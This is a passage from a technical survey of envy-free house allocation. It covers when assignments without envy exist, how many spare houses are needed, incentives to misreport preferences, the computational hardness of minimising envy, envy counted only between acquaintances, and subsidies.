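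Within this family, a rule is strategyproof exactly when it is envy-free. Both properties require each trade to suit the two agents who make it, according to their own rankings. Outside the family, a rule can have either property without the other. Random serial dictatorship and the probabilistic serial rule each have only one of them.

The probabilistic serial rule can also start from equal division. Onur Kesten proved in 2009 that it gives the same chances as a version of top trading cycles in which agents begin with equal shares of every house and trade them in sequence. In that version, earlier trades between others affect what an agent can trade later, and an agent may be able to gain by changing the sequence. In a pairwise exchange rule, by contrast, a trade between two agents never depends on what a third agent reports.

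### When agents may refuse houses

The conflict is worse if agents may prefer no house to some of the houses. Basteck and Ehlers proved that, with three or more agents, a strategyproof and envy-free rule must then sometimes leave a house empty even though an agent without one would accept it. The proof assumes no other kind of efficiency.

Random serial dictatorship avoids that outcome, because an agent always takes an acceptable house if one is left. But the probabilities it gives agents before the draw can still be wasteful. Basteck and Ehlers (2026), in *Strategy-Proof and Minimally Wasteful Random Assignment*, give an example with four agents and three houses, where each agent accepts only two of the houses. Agent 1 prefers a to c, agent 2 prefers b to c, and agents 3 and 4 prefer b to a. If agents 1 and 2 choose first, they take a and b, and c stays empty because agents 3 and 4 don't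 want it. This happens in 4 of the 24 orders. In another four, agent 1 chooses last and all three houses are already taken. Agent 1 therefore gets nothing with probability 1/6, and c, which agent 1 would accept, stays empty with probability 1/6.

The office can't fix this after the draw, because no single order produces both problems. Basteck and Ehlers proved that under every strategyproof and ex-post efficient rule that treats equals equally, there are reports for which an agent and a house they would accept each go unmatched with a probability of at least 1/6. With three houses or four agents, random serial dictatorship never does worse than that.

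## When can houses be assigned so that nobody envies anybody?

Whether houses can be assigned without envy depends on the agents' preferences and the number of spare houses. Leaving contested houses empty can prevent envy, but it wastes good houses, and agents can sometimes gain by lying about their preferences. A lottery can give agents chances that nobody envies, but somebody may still envy another agent's house after the draw.

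### When every house has an occupant

When there are as many houses as agents, an envy-free assignment must give every agent a favourite house. If preferences are strict, such an assignment exists exactly when no two agents rank the same house first.

Ties make the check slightly harder, because an agent may have several favourites. Gan, Suksompong and Voudouris (2019), in *Envy-Freeness in House Allocation Problems*, describe a test that links each agent to each of their favourites and then looks for a perfect matching, which is a set of links that pairs every agent with a different house. Standard algorithms quickly find one or show that none exists. Suppose agent 1's favourites are a and b, agent 2's only favourite is a, and agent 3's favourites are b and c. Agent 2 must have a, so agent 1 takes b and agent 3 takes c. If agent 3's only favourite were b, the three agents would have just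 two favourites between them, so one agent would not get a favourite.

A theorem that Philip Hall proved in 1935 shows that every agent can have a favourite house unless some group of agents has fewer favourites between them than it has members.

If ten agents rank ten houses at random, an envy-free assignment exists only if all their favourites differ. The chance of that is 10!/10¹⁰, or about 1 in 2,756.

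### Leaving a contested house empty

An agent can envy only another agent, so wanting an empty house doesn't count as envy. In an example from Gan and colleagues, agent 1 ranks three houses a, b, c, and agent 2 ranks them a, c, b. Both want house a most, so if either gets it, the other will be envious. If the office leaves house a empty, it can give b to agent 1 and c to agent 2, and neither envies the other.

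With two agents and strict preferences, an envy-free assignment exists whenever their rankings differ. The agents must then rank some two houses in opposite orders, so each can get the one they prefer while the other houses stay empty. If their rankings are identical, both agents prefer the same house in any pair, so whoever gets the other house envies the other agent.

With more agents, every pair must still disagree about something, but this is no longer enough.

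### An algorithm for any number of agents

Gan and colleagues found a fast method that always settles the question:

1. Link each agent to all their favourites among the houses still available.
2. If every agent can have a different house that they are linked to, assign the houses in this way and stop.
3. Otherwise, find a group of agents who are linked to fewer houses than the group has members. Choose one that contains no smaller group of this kind.
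4. Remove every house linked to the group. If there are still enough houses for all the agents, return to step 1. If not, no envy-free assignment exists.

Each round that doesn't end the search removes at least one house, so the method needs at most m − n + 1 rounds.

In one of their examples, there are three agents and four houses. Agent 1 ranks a first, then c and d equally, then b. Agent 2 ranks the houses in the order a, d, b, c. Agent 3 ranks b first, then a, then c and d equally.

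| Round | Available houses | Agent 1's favourites | Agent 2's favourites | Agent 3's favourites | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a, b, c, d | a | a | b | Agents 1 and 2 have one favourite between them, so a goes. |
| 2 | b, c, d | c, d | d | b | Agent 1 gets c, agent 2 gets d and agent 3 gets b. |

Agent 2 would rather have a, but nobody lives there, and agent 1 likes c as much as d.

The outcome changes if agent 1 prefers d to c. Agents 1 and 2 then both want d in round two, so the office removes it as well. Only b and c remain for three agents, so no envy-free assignment exists, even though no two agents have the same ranking.

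### Why the removed houses are useless

If two agents have the same single favourite house, at least one of them will envy whoever gets it, so any envy-free assignment must leave that house unassigned.

Larger groups need a counting argument. Suppose an envy-free assignment uses some of the houses that the office removes because of a group. Divide the group's members into two sets:

- Some members have a favourite among the houses that the assignment uses. Each of them must get such a house, since otherwise they would envy the agent who lives there. There are therefore at most as many of these members as used favourites.
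- The other members' favourites all stand empty. These members form a smaller group, and no smaller group has fewer favourites than members. There are therefore at most as many of them as empty favourites.

The group would have at most as many members as favourite houses, but the office chose a group with more members than favourites. The same reasoning applies in every later round, because the houses removed earlier have already been ruled out.

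The second half of the argument fails if the group contains a smaller one of the same kind. In round one of the example, all three agents have only two favourites between them, a and b, so they also meet the first condition in step 3. Removing both houses would leave two houses for three agents, and the office would wrongly conclude that no envy-free assignment exists. But only agent 3 wants b most, so the only conflict is between agents 1 and 2 over a.

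To find a suitable group, the office first gives as many agents as possible one of their favourite houses. It then starts the group with any agent who missed out, adds the agents who hold that agent's favourites, then the agents who hold those agents' favourites, and so on. In the example, it might give a to agent 1 and b to agent 3. Agent 2 misses out, and their favourite is a, so agent 1 joins the group. Agent 1 has no other favourite, so the group is complete without agent 3.

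Every favourite the office reaches in this way already has a holder. If one were free, the agents along the path could each move to another favourite, and one more agent would have a house. The group therefore consists of the holders and the one agent left without a house, so it has exactly one more member than there are favourites. Gan and colleagues prove that it contains no smaller group of the same kind.

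*Weighted Envy-Freeness in House Allocation* (2024) adapts the method to agents with unequal claims, such as a family and a single person. If one agent has twice another's weight, the second agent counts as envious only if they value the first agent's house at more than twice their own. A house can therefore be acceptable when assigned to one agent but not to another, so the method deletes individual agent-house links as well as whole houses.

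### Good houses stand empty

In the example with two agents and three houses, the office could give agent 1 house a instead of house b. Agent 1 would be better off, and agent 2 would still have house c. The only envy-free assignment is therefore not Pareto efficient.

The office can't avoid this by choosing a different envy-free assignment, because no agent would do better in one. The algorithm removes only houses that no envy-free assignment can use, and it gives every agent a favourite among the rest.

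Spare houses can remove envy when two agents share a favourite, but if preferences are strict, the resulting envy-free assignment is never efficient. In an efficient assignment, nobody prefers an empty house to their own, because they could move there without making anyone worse off. If the assignment is also envy-free, nobody prefers an occupied house either, so every agent must have their favourite of all the houses. This is impossible when two agents have the same favourite.

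Avoiding envy can greatly reduce the number of agents who get a house they like. In *The Cost and Complexity of Minimizing Envy in House Allocation*, Madathil, Misra and Sethia (2024) consider agents who either like a house or don't. Their simplest example has n agents and 2n − 1 houses, and everybody likes the same n − 1 houses. If anyone gets one of these, someone who doesn't will envy them, so the only envy-free assignment gives everyone a house they don't like. With ten agents, this leaves all nine good houses empty, although nine of the agents could have had one.

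That example has many houses that nobody likes, but Madathil and colleagues show that the loss can be just as serious without them. Suppose 20 agents are choosing among 30 houses. Agent 1 likes the first ten houses, agent 2 likes the next ten, and the other 18 agents all like the last ten. At most 12 agents can get a house they like. But the last ten houses are too few for the 18 agents who like them, so an envy-free assignment must leave all ten empty. Agents 1 and 2 then get houses they like, and the other 18 get houses that only agent 1 or agent 2 likes. In larger versions of the example, the ratio between the two totals, here 12 to 2, grows in proportion to the number of agents.

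Envy can be avoided without any loss of welfare if demand is spread evenly. Suppose every agent likes the same number of houses and every house is liked by the same number of agents. If there are more houses than agents, each agent likes more houses than each house has agents who like it. The members of any group therefore like, between them, at least as many houses as there are members, so by Hall's theorem everyone can have a house they like.

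### How many houses are enough?

The number of spare houses needed depends on how much agents disagree. If two agents have identical strict rankings, one will envy the other however many spare houses there are. At the other extreme, researchers assume that each agent's ranking is drawn independently, with every order equally likely.

Gan and colleagues proved that, in this case, an envy-free assignment almost certainly exists in large markets if m ≥ cn log n, where c is any constant above e ≈ 2.718 and log is the natural logarithm. In their proof, each agent has a random value between 0 and 1 for each house. The office assigns a house only if exactly one agent values it above 1 − 1/n, and that agent takes it unless they already have one. If everyone gets a house this way, nobody is envious, because each agent values their own house above 1 − 1/n and all the other occupied houses below it.

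It remains to check that everyone does get a house. The chance that a given house suits a given agent and nobody else is

(1/n)(1 − 1/n)ⁿ⁻¹,

which is close to 1/(en) when n is large. With more than en log n houses, the chance that none of them suits a particular agent is smaller than 1/n by a margin that grows with n. Even after adding up these chances for all n agents, the total approaches zero.

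Because this procedure ignores many usable houses, it requires far more houses than necessary. Manurangsi and Suksompong (2020) showed in *Closing Gaps in Asymptotic Fair Division* that the threshold is m = en. As n grows, the probability that an envy-free assignment exists approaches 1 if the number of houses per agent stays above e by any fixed amount, and 0 if it stays below e by any fixed amount.

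The proof uses a simpler version of the algorithm for strict preferences. An agent without a house asks for their favourite among the houses still available. If it is free, they hold it for now. If another agent holds it, the two agents have the same favourite, so the office removes the house and leaves both without one. This continues until everyone holds a house or no houses are left.

Let X be the number of free houses and Y the number that agents hold. At the start, X = m and Y = 0. Because the rankings are random, an agent's next request is equally likely to be for any available house. There are two possibilities:

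- With probability X/(X + Y), the house is free. X falls by one and Y rises by one.
- With probability Y/(X + Y), another agent holds it. Y falls by one and X stays the same.

On average, then, each request lowers X by X/(X + Y) and changes Y by (X − Y)/(X + Y). In a large market, the random ups and downs are small compared with the totals, so X and Y closely follow a smooth curve. Dividing the second change by the first gives its slope:

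dY/dX = Y/X − 1.

The solution that starts from Y = 0 at X = m is Y = X log(m/X). The number of agents with houses rises while free houses outnumber held ones, peaks when the two are equal, at X = Y = m/e, and then falls. The procedure succeeds only if Y reaches n, the total number of agents, so m/e must be at least n. If m/e equals n, the office has removed about 26% of the houses by the time Y reaches n, each because two agents wanted it.

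The following table compares these numbers with the number of houses needed for an even chance that all the agents' favourites differ. An assignment can be both envy-free and efficient only if all the favourites differ. The calculation is the same as for the chance that no two people in a room share a birthday.

| Agents | Houses at the dividing line, en | Houses at en log n | Houses for an even chance that all favourites differ |
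|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 27 | 63 | about 70 |
| 100 | 272 | 1,252 | about 7,200 |
| 1,000 | 2,718 | 18,777 | about 721,000 |

The first two columns of house counts come from results about very large markets, so they are only a rough guide for ten agents. But the last column shows a clear gap with 1,000 agents, where fewer than three houses per agent are enough to avoid envy, while avoiding both envy and waste takes hundreds.

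Real people's preferences usually agree more than random ones do, since most people prefer a large, quiet room to a small, noisy one. Madathil and colleagues simulated agents of a few types, where agents of the same type like the same houses. With 120 agents of five types and 120 houses, even the assignments that minimized the number of envious agents left an average of 3.83 envious. Ten spare houses reduced the average to zero. But when 30 agents all liked the same houses, ten spare houses only reduced the average from about 15 to 10.

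An authority may care more about envy between groups, such as income groups among applicants for social housing, than about envy between individuals. In *Asymptotic Existence of Class Envy-free Matchings*, Yokoyama and Igarashi (2025) say that one group envies another if its members could get more total value from the other group's houses than from their own. An assignment without envy between individuals has none between groups either, so the results above also apply to groups, but the assignments are still wasteful. Yokoyama and Igarashi propose that the groups take turns picking the house that adds most to their total value. This never leaves empty a house that would benefit some group. When there are many agents, it also almost certainly avoids envy between groups, under certain conditions on the number and size of the groups.

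### Why agents may gain by lying

All these methods take the agents' rankings as given. If the office has to ask for them, an agent may get a better house by hiding a conflict that would have made the office leave that house empty.

Suppose there are two agents and four houses. Agent 1 ranks the houses a, b, c, d, and agent 2 ranks them a, b, d, c. The agents disagree only about c and d, so the only envy-free assignment gives c to agent 1 and d to agent 2. Now suppose agent 1 reports b, a, d, c instead. According to the reports, the agents disagree only about a and b, so the only envy-free assignment gives b to agent 1 and a to agent 2. By lying, agent 1 gets their second choice instead of their third.

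In each case only one assignment is envy-free, so the office has no choice. Therefore, no rule that selects an envy-free assignment whenever one exists can be strategyproof here.

Agent 2 gains even more from the lie, moving from their third choice to their first. By their true preferences, agent 1 now envies agent 2, but both are better off than if agent 1 had been honest. They both gain because the new assignment is efficient, while preventing envy under honest reports required an inefficient one.

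Lying is also risky. If agent 2 actually ranks the houses b, a, c, d, the same lie leaves the agents disagreeing only about c and d, and agent 1 gets d, their last choice. An honest report would have got agent 1 their first choice, a.

Three houses are enough for the conflict, though the argument is longer because the rule may choose any assignment when no envy-free one exists. Suppose both agents rank the houses a, b, c. Either agent could get b by reporting b, a, c, because the two reports would then differ only on a and b, and the only envy-free assignment would give each agent the one they ranked first. A strategyproof rule must therefore give each agent at least their second choice when both are honest, so one gets a and the other gets b. Let agent 1 be the one who gets a. Now suppose agent 1's true ranking is a, c, b, while agent 2's is still a, b, c. If both are honest, they disagree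 only about b and c, so the only envy-free assignment gives c to agent 1 and b to agent 2. But agent 1 would get a by reporting a, b, c, so the rule isn't strategyproof.

Both examples extend to more agents if each added agent brings a house that they rank first and that agents 1 and 2 rank below all the original houses. In the four-house example, the office can also have any number of further spare houses, as long as agents 1 and 2 both rank them in the same order, below their top two houses and above c and d. The conflict therefore arises for any number of agents from two up, whenever there is at least one spare house.

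Truthfulness and fairness conflict even more in the related problem where an agent may receive several goods. According to *Envy Cycle Elimination with Strategic Agents* (Amanatidis, Birmpas and Reiffenhäuser, 2026), no truthful rule without lotteries comes within a fixed factor of any common standard of fairness, even with two agents. However, *Designing Truthful Mechanisms for Asymptotic Fair Division* (Garg, 2025) presents a randomised rule that is truthful on average and almost always envy-free when values are random and goods are plentiful.

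The conflict disappears when there are as many houses as agents. An envy-free assignment then gives every agent a favourite house. If preferences are strict, no other assignment is efficient, so every efficient rule must select the envy-free assignment when there is one. Serial dictatorship and top trading cycles both do so, and both are strategyproof. This does not contradict the impossibility that Shende and Purohit proved for lotteries, because their result concerns rules that are envy-free for all possible reports, including those for which every final assignment makes someone envious.

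Ties limit the choice of rules, but they don't bring the conflict back. If agents choose in turn and break ties alphabetically, someone may miss out on a favourite even though everyone could have had one. The office needs a rule that stays efficient when agents report ties, such as the generalised versions of top trading cycles developed by Jaramillo, Manjunath and others. The office can hand out the houses in any way and then let the agents trade.

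## What can be done when some envy is unavoidable?

If no envy-free assignment exists, a housing office can still try to keep envy low. Finding the assignment with the least envy is easy when there are as many houses as agents. Spare houses can reduce envy, but they make the best assignment much harder to find because the office has to choose which houses to leave empty.

### Three measures of envy

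Madathil and colleagues compare three measures: the number of envious agents, the total envy, and the envy of the most envious agent. They measure an agent's envy by counting the others whose houses the agent prefers. In their example with four agents and four houses, the measures favour different assignments:

| Agent | Ranking | House in assignment A | Agents envied in A | House in assignment B | Agents envied in B |
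|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | h1, h2, h3, h4 | h1 | 0 | h1 | 0 |
| 2 | h1, h2, h3, h4 | h4 | 3 | h2 | 1 |
| 3 | h2, h3, h4, h1 | h2 | 0 | h3 | 1 |
| 4 | h3, h4, h1, h2 | h3 | 0 | h4 | 1 |

Agents 1 and 2 share a favourite house, so at least one agent must be envious. Assignment A has only one envious agent, who envies all three others. Assignment B has three envious agents, who each envy one other agent. Both assignments have a total envy of 3, the lowest possible.

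In *The Degree of Fairness in Efficient House Allocation*, Hosseini and colleagues measure envy by value instead, adding up how much more an agent values each house they prefer than their own. Suppose all four agents value their first choice at 10, their second at 9, their third at 8 and their last at 1. Agent 2's envy in assignment A is then 9 + 8 + 7 = 24, while total envy in assignment B is only 3. This measure distinguishes mild from severe envy, but the office has to ask agents for numbers as well as rankings.

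### Why equal numbers are easy

When there are as many houses as agents, every house is occupied, so an agent's envy depends only on which house they get. An agent who gets their third choice, for example, always envies two others. The office can therefore give each pairing of an agent with a house a fixed amount of envy and use a standard algorithm to find the assignment with the least total envy.

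To minimise the number of envious agents, the office can give each pairing a weight of 0 if the house is one of the agent's favourites and 1 otherwise, then choose the assignment with the lowest total weight. To minimise total envy, it can use the agent's envy as the weight. To minimise the greatest envy, it can rule out all pairings with envy above some limit, and lower that limit as far as possible while everyone can still get a house.

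These methods take the agents' preferences as given, but agents may have reason to lie. Suppose three agents all prefer house a to b and b to c. One of them has to take c. If that agent falsely reports b as its first choice, the office can limit envy to one agent only by giving b to the liar and a to one of the others. The liar is then certain to get b instead of c, so no rule that minimises the number of envious agents can be strategyproof in this case. The same lie works if the rule minimises total envy, and it still works if there are spare houses that everyone ranks last.

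### Why spare houses make the problem hard

When there are more houses than agents, an agent's own house no longer determines whether they feel envy, because envy also depends on which houses are left empty. Kamiyama and colleagues proved that minimising the number of envious agents is then NP-hard, even if each agent only likes or dislikes each house. A fast algorithm for an NP-hard problem would give fast algorithms for every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most researchers believe no such algorithm exists, but nobody has proved it.

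The proof starts from another NP-hard problem, minimum coverage, where the task is to choose a given number of sets with the fewest distinct elements between them. Suppose we must choose two of the sets S = {1, 2}, T = {2, 3} and U = {4, 5}. The best choice is S and T, which contain three elements between them, while any other pair contains four.

Kamiyama and colleagues turn this into a housing problem:

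- Each set becomes a good house, together with an agent who likes only that house.
- Each element becomes an agent who likes the good house of every set that contains it.
- The other houses are plain ones that nobody likes. There are just few enough of them that the office must use at least as many good houses as there are sets to choose.

The example has three set agents, five element agents and six plain houses, so at least two of the eight agents must live in good houses.

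The office can give each good house it uses to the matching set agent without increasing the number of envious agents. If someone else has the house, the two agents can swap. The same houses stay occupied, the set agent stops being envious, and at most one other agent becomes envious. After these swaps, the envious agents are exactly the elements of the chosen sets. Using the good houses for S and T makes three agents envious, while any other pair makes four envious. A fast method for minimising the number of envious agents would therefore also solve minimum coverage.

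Element 2 belongs to both S and T, but its agent counts only once. Total envy would count that agent twice, so this proof doesn't show that minimising total envy is hard. Hosseini and colleagues still described that problem's complexity as unknown in *Fair Societies* (November 2025).

Minimising the greatest envy is also NP-hard. Madathil and colleagues proved that it is hard even to decide whether the office can allocate the houses so that no agent envies more than one other. Both hardness results hold when each agent likes at most two houses. If each agent likes only one, all three measures are easy to minimise, because everyone else who likes a house envies whoever gets it and envies no one else. The envy caused by giving out a house therefore doesn't depend on who gets the other houses.

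NP-hardness concerns the worst cases, and many real problems may be easier. Madathil and colleagues show how to discard houses until at most 2(n − 1) remain without changing the answer. They also give methods that work well when agents or houses fall into a few types.

Weakening the standard of fairness can make it harder to find out whether a fair assignment exists. Kamiyama and colleagues call an assignment proportional if each agent values their own house at least as much as the average occupied house. If an agent values the three occupied houses at 10, 6 and 2, the average is 6, so the house worth 6 is good enough, even though the agent envies whoever has the one worth 10. Every envy-free assignment is proportional. The office can quickly find out whether an envy-free assignment exists, but deciding whether a proportional one exists is NP-hard.

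### Can a fast method come close?

The office might accept an assignment in which almost as many agents as possible are free of envy. Kamiyama and colleagues showed that a fast method for finding such an assignment would also help with another hard problem, maximum balanced biclique. In that problem, points on the left of a diagram are linked to points on the right, and the task is to find the largest k for which some k points on the left are all linked to the same k points on the right.

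Each point on the left becomes an agent, and each point on the right becomes a numbered house. Each agent likes all the houses it is linked to equally. It prefers every unlinked house to the linked ones, and among the unlinked houses it prefers higher numbers. There are also as many poor houses as agents, and all agents rank these in the same order, below every other house.

If the diagram contains a biclique of k agents and k numbered houses, the office can give those houses to those agents and put everyone else in poor houses. The k agents like these k houses equally, so none of them is envious.

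Conversely, suppose that k agents are free of envy, where k is at least two. None of them can be in a poor house, because that agent would envy another member of the group or another member would envy them. If we list the agents by house number, each agent in the first half must have a link to every house in the second half, since they would otherwise envy its occupant. The first half of the agents and the second half of the houses therefore form a biclique with about k/2 agents and k/2 houses.

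How much this rules out depends on how hard it is to approximate the largest biclique. Manurangsi (2026), in *Improved Approximation Algorithm for Maximum Balanced Biclique*, notes that nobody has shown this to be NP-hard for any constant factor above 1. Kamiyama and colleagues therefore rely on stronger assumptions. Their strongest result is that, if the Small Set Expansion Hypothesis is true, it is NP-hard to guarantee a number of envy-free agents within a factor of n^(1−γ) of the maximum for any constant γ > 0. A factor of n is trivial, because the office can achieve it by giving one agent their favourite house.

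*Graph Partitioning with Demands* (2026) defines the hypothesis for networks in which every point has the same number of links. The hypothesis is that it is NP-hard to distinguish networks where some small set of points has few links to the outside from networks where every set of that size has nearly all its links to the outside.

The hypothesis implies the Unique Games Conjecture. Lance Fortnow reported in *Open No More* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, that OpenAI released a proof of the conjecture in October 2026, with a version for the proof checker Lean. *Graph Partitioning with Demands* doesn't treat the conjecture as established, because the Lean version contains a placeholder where part of the proof should be. Even if the conjecture is true, it is not known to imply the hypothesis. Raghavendra, Steurer and Tulsiani (2010) proved in *Reductions Between Expansion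 Problems* that the hypothesis is equivalent to a stronger version of the conjecture, which says that the problem stays hard even for cases that meet an extra condition. Hershkowitz and Huang (2026) still treated the hypothesis as an assumption in *Flows in High Degree Places* in November 2026, so the strongest limit on approximation remains conditional.

Kamiyama and colleagues also proved a weaker limit, a factor of n^γ for some constant γ > 0. Their proof assumes that, for some δ > 0, algorithms that take about 2^(n^δ) steps can't solve every problem in NP, even if they use randomness. In late October 2026, OpenAI refuted a related assumption, the exponential-time hypothesis, with a new algorithm. Its running time has an exponent of about n log log n/√(log n), according to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). For large n, this exponent is still greater than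 n^δ for any δ below 1, so the algorithm doesn't contradict Kamiyama and colleagues' assumption.

### Leaving agents without a house

Hosseini and colleagues (2024) allow the office to leave some agents without a house, which counts as a value of zero. They look for the envy-free assignment that houses the most agents. A version of the method that removes contested houses finds it quickly.

Suppose two agents both like house a, and neither puts any value on house b, the only other house. The office can avoid envy by leaving a empty and giving b to one of them, but then one agent has no house and the other has one they don't value.

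This approach works only if agents see some houses as worthless. If everyone puts some value on every house, any agent without a house envies every agent who has one. An envy-free assignment must then give a house to everyone or to no one.

### Putting total value first

The same paper also considers an office that requires the greatest possible total value and then minimises envy among the assignments that achieve it. Each agent's envy again depends only on their own house, even when there are spare houses. If an agent preferred an empty house to their own, they could move there and raise the total, so every house they prefer must be occupied. The office can therefore combine value and envy into a single score for each pairing, with enough weight on value that it always comes first.

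Requiring the greatest possible total value can create avoidable envy. Suppose agent 1 values houses a, b and c at 10, 6 and 0, and agent 2 values them at 10, 0 and 6. If a is left empty, agent 1 gets b and agent 2 gets c, then neither envies the other and the total value is 12. The greatest possible total is 16, but it requires giving a to one agent, whom the other then envies.

Hosseini and colleagues compare this requirement with maximizing the worst-off agent's value and with requiring only that everyone be housed.

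| What the office wants | Greatest total value | Greatest value for the worst-off agent | Everyone housed, with spare houses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No envy, if possible | fast | fast | fast |
| Fewest envious agents | fast | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Least total envy | fast | as hard as in the next column | unknown |
| Least envy for the most envious agent | listed as open | NP-hard | NP-hard |

Because the envy in each pairing is fixed, there is also a fast method for the case listed as open. The office can rule out pairings with more than a certain amount of envy, check whether the remaining pairings still allow the greatest total value, and lower the limit until they don't. Raising the worst-off agent's value doesn't fix the envy in each pairing in the same way, because the office may still be able to leave popular houses empty.

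The paper also reports simulations with five agents and either five or ten houses, with 100 random cases for each setting. Extra houses reduced envy and raised total value. Minimising the number of envious agents without the value requirement led to more total envy than putting value first and then minimising total envy. This happened because an allocation with one very envious agent ranks above one with several mildly envious agents when only the number of envious agents counts. Minimising total envy without the value requirement lowered total value because it left highly valued houses empty.

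Madathil and colleagues proved that when there are as many houses as agents, and each agent either likes a house or doesn't, a single assignment maximises total value and minimises all three measures of envy. An agent who doesn't get a house they like envies one other agent for each house they like. The office should therefore satisfy as many agents as possible and, where it has a choice, favour those who like the most houses. But when there are more houses than agents, minimising any of the three measures can greatly reduce total value.

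Maximising reported value encourages agents to exaggerate. Suppose agent 1 values a at 10 and b at 6, while agent 2 values them at 9 and 6. Agent 1 gets a if both report honestly, but agent 2 can get it by claiming to value it at 11.

### Moving only a few agents

An office may want to improve an existing assignment without moving everyone. *Fair Societies* gives a method for minimising the number of envious agents while moving at most q agents. The method can also minimise total envy or the greatest envy.

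One of the paper's examples has five agents and eight houses. An equals sign marks a tie, and each agent prefers the houses they list to those they don't.

| Agent | Ranking | House before | House after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | h2 = h4 = h5, h8, h1 | h1 | h8 |
| 2 | h4 = h5, h2, h1, h8 | h2 | h1 |
| 3 | h2 = h5, h4, h7, h3 | h3 | h7 |
| 4 | h2 = h5, h4, h3, h7 | h4 | h3 |
| 5 | h2 = h4, h5, h6, h1 | h5 | h6 |

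All five agents are envious before the moves, and none are afterward. Removing all envy requires leaving h2, h4 and h5 empty. If the office makes only the moves that empty one of these houses, all five agents are still envious, so it can't find the solution by looking for one improvement at a time.

Agents 2, 4 and 5 end up with worse houses than they had. If they owned their original houses, they could refuse to move. They could also trade among themselves so that agent 2 gets h4, agent 4 gets h5 and agent 5 gets h2. Each would then have a favourite house, and only agents 1 and 3 would be envious.

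The method's running time is at most proportional to 3^(3q(d+1)) multiplied by a power of the number of agents and houses. Here q is the number of moves, and d is the length of the longest list or the number of agents who list the most popular house, whichever is greater. The time grows slowly as more houses are added, but the first factor can be enormous. With three moves and d = 4, it is 3⁴⁵, or about 3 × 10²¹. Particular cases may take much less time.

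For single-peaked preferences, such as those over appointment times, *Fair Societies* also gives a fast method that minimises the number of envious agents without limiting how many agents move. A related method checks whether any assignment with the fewest envious agents is also Pareto efficient. In the paper's simulations, minimising envy reduced total value only slightly when preferences were single-peaked.

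Both methods take the agents' rankings as given. Even when preferences are single-peaked, an agent can still gain from the earlier lie. If the houses are ordered a, b, c, both the true ranking a, b, c and the false ranking b, a, c are single-peaked.

### Counting envy only between acquaintances

Agents may not know or care what strangers get, so Beynier and colleagues counted envy only between acquaintances. If two agents with the same favourite house have never met, the office can give it to one without making the other envious.

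Counting only envy between acquaintances doesn't make envy easier to minimise. Inamdar, Jain and Pandey (2026), in *Minimum Envy Graphical House Allocation Beyond Identical Valuations*, credit Beynier and colleagues with showing that the problem is NP-hard even if each agent knows at most one other. Dhar, Hota and colleagues (2025), in *Minimizing Envy and Maximizing Happiness in Graphical House Allocation*, proved that minimising the number of envious agents is NP-hard even with as many houses as agents. Whether an agent who misses out on a favourite is envious depends on which houses their acquaintances get, so the envy caused by giving a particular house to a particular agent isn't fixed. It is fixed if each agent likes only one house, and Dhar and colleagues give a fast method for that case.

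Yes-or-no preferences also help if each agent knows at most one other. Inamdar and colleagues showed that, with as many houses as agents, the office can quickly find an assignment with at most one case of envy. When three houses are available to two acquaintances, the first must give the same answer, yes or no, for at least two of them. The second agent picks one of those two and the first takes the other, so neither is envious.

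The office can repeat this for each pair while at least three houses remain. If the number of agents is odd, at least one agent has no acquaintance and can take whatever is left, so nobody is envious. If everyone belongs to a pair, only two houses remain for the last pair, and one agent in that pair may envy the other.

In their 2023 paper, Hosseini, Payan and colleagues studied agents who all value the houses alike. The envy between two acquaintances is then the difference in value between their houses. Suppose three agents form a chain, in which the middle one knows both others, and the houses are worth 1, 5 and 10. Assigning the houses in order along the chain gives total envy of 4 + 5 = 9. Putting the worst house in the middle gives 4 + 9 = 13. The office can minimise total envy quickly for a chain, a circle or a group in which everyone knows everyone, but the general problem is NP-hard.

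Many buildings contain identical flats. Inamdar and colleagues found a method that is fast when there are only a few types of flat and the network of acquaintances is close to a tree, meaning it has few closed loops. On general networks, the problem is NP-hard even with two types.

These methods ignore envy between strangers, so new envy can arise when agents meet. They also assume that the office already knows the agents' preferences and who knows whom.

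### Paying agents to remove envy

An office with money can pay agents who get less attractive houses, but a payment to one agent may make another envious. Suppose three agents have these values, in euros, and the office gives a to agent 1, b to agent 2 and c to agent 3:

| Agent | Value of a | Value of b | Value of c | Subsidy needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | 50 | 30 | 10 | 20 |
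| 3 | 30 | 30 | 20 | 30 |

Agent 2 values agent 1's house €20 more than their own, so they need a €20 subsidy. Agent 3 values agent 2's house only €10 more than their own, but agent 2 now also has €20, so agent 3 needs €30. To find the smallest subsidy an agent needs, the office adds up these differences along every chain of agents that starts with that agent and takes the largest total. This works only if no other assignment of the same houses would give the agents a higher total value.

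In 2024, Choo and colleagues proved that minimising the total subsidy is NP-hard in general, as Dhar and colleagues report. It can be done efficiently if all agents assign the same values to the houses or if the number of spare houses is fixed. When the number of spare houses is fixed, the office can try every possible choice of houses to leave empty.

*The Complexity of Minimizing Subsidies in Envy-Free House Allocation* examines yes-or-no preferences, where an agent values each house they like at one unit of money. No agent needs more than one unit, and at least one needs nothing, so n − 1 units are always enough for n agents. If there are as many houses as agents and everyone likes the same single house, the office must pay the full n − 1. Finding the minimum is still NP-hard, because the office again faces a version of the minimum coverage problem. There are fast methods when agents with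 yes-or-no preferences belong to a small number of types, or when agents with any values belong to two types.

In the yes-or-no case, if the minimum subsidy is above zero, the assignment that achieves it gives as many agents as possible a house they like, so it is Pareto efficient. But if no subsidy is needed, the office may leave good houses empty.

The smallest subsidies also depend on what agents report, so agents can gain by lying. In the three-agent example, suppose agent 3 claims that b is worth €35 instead of €30. The assignment stays the same, but agent 3's subsidy rises from €30 to €35.
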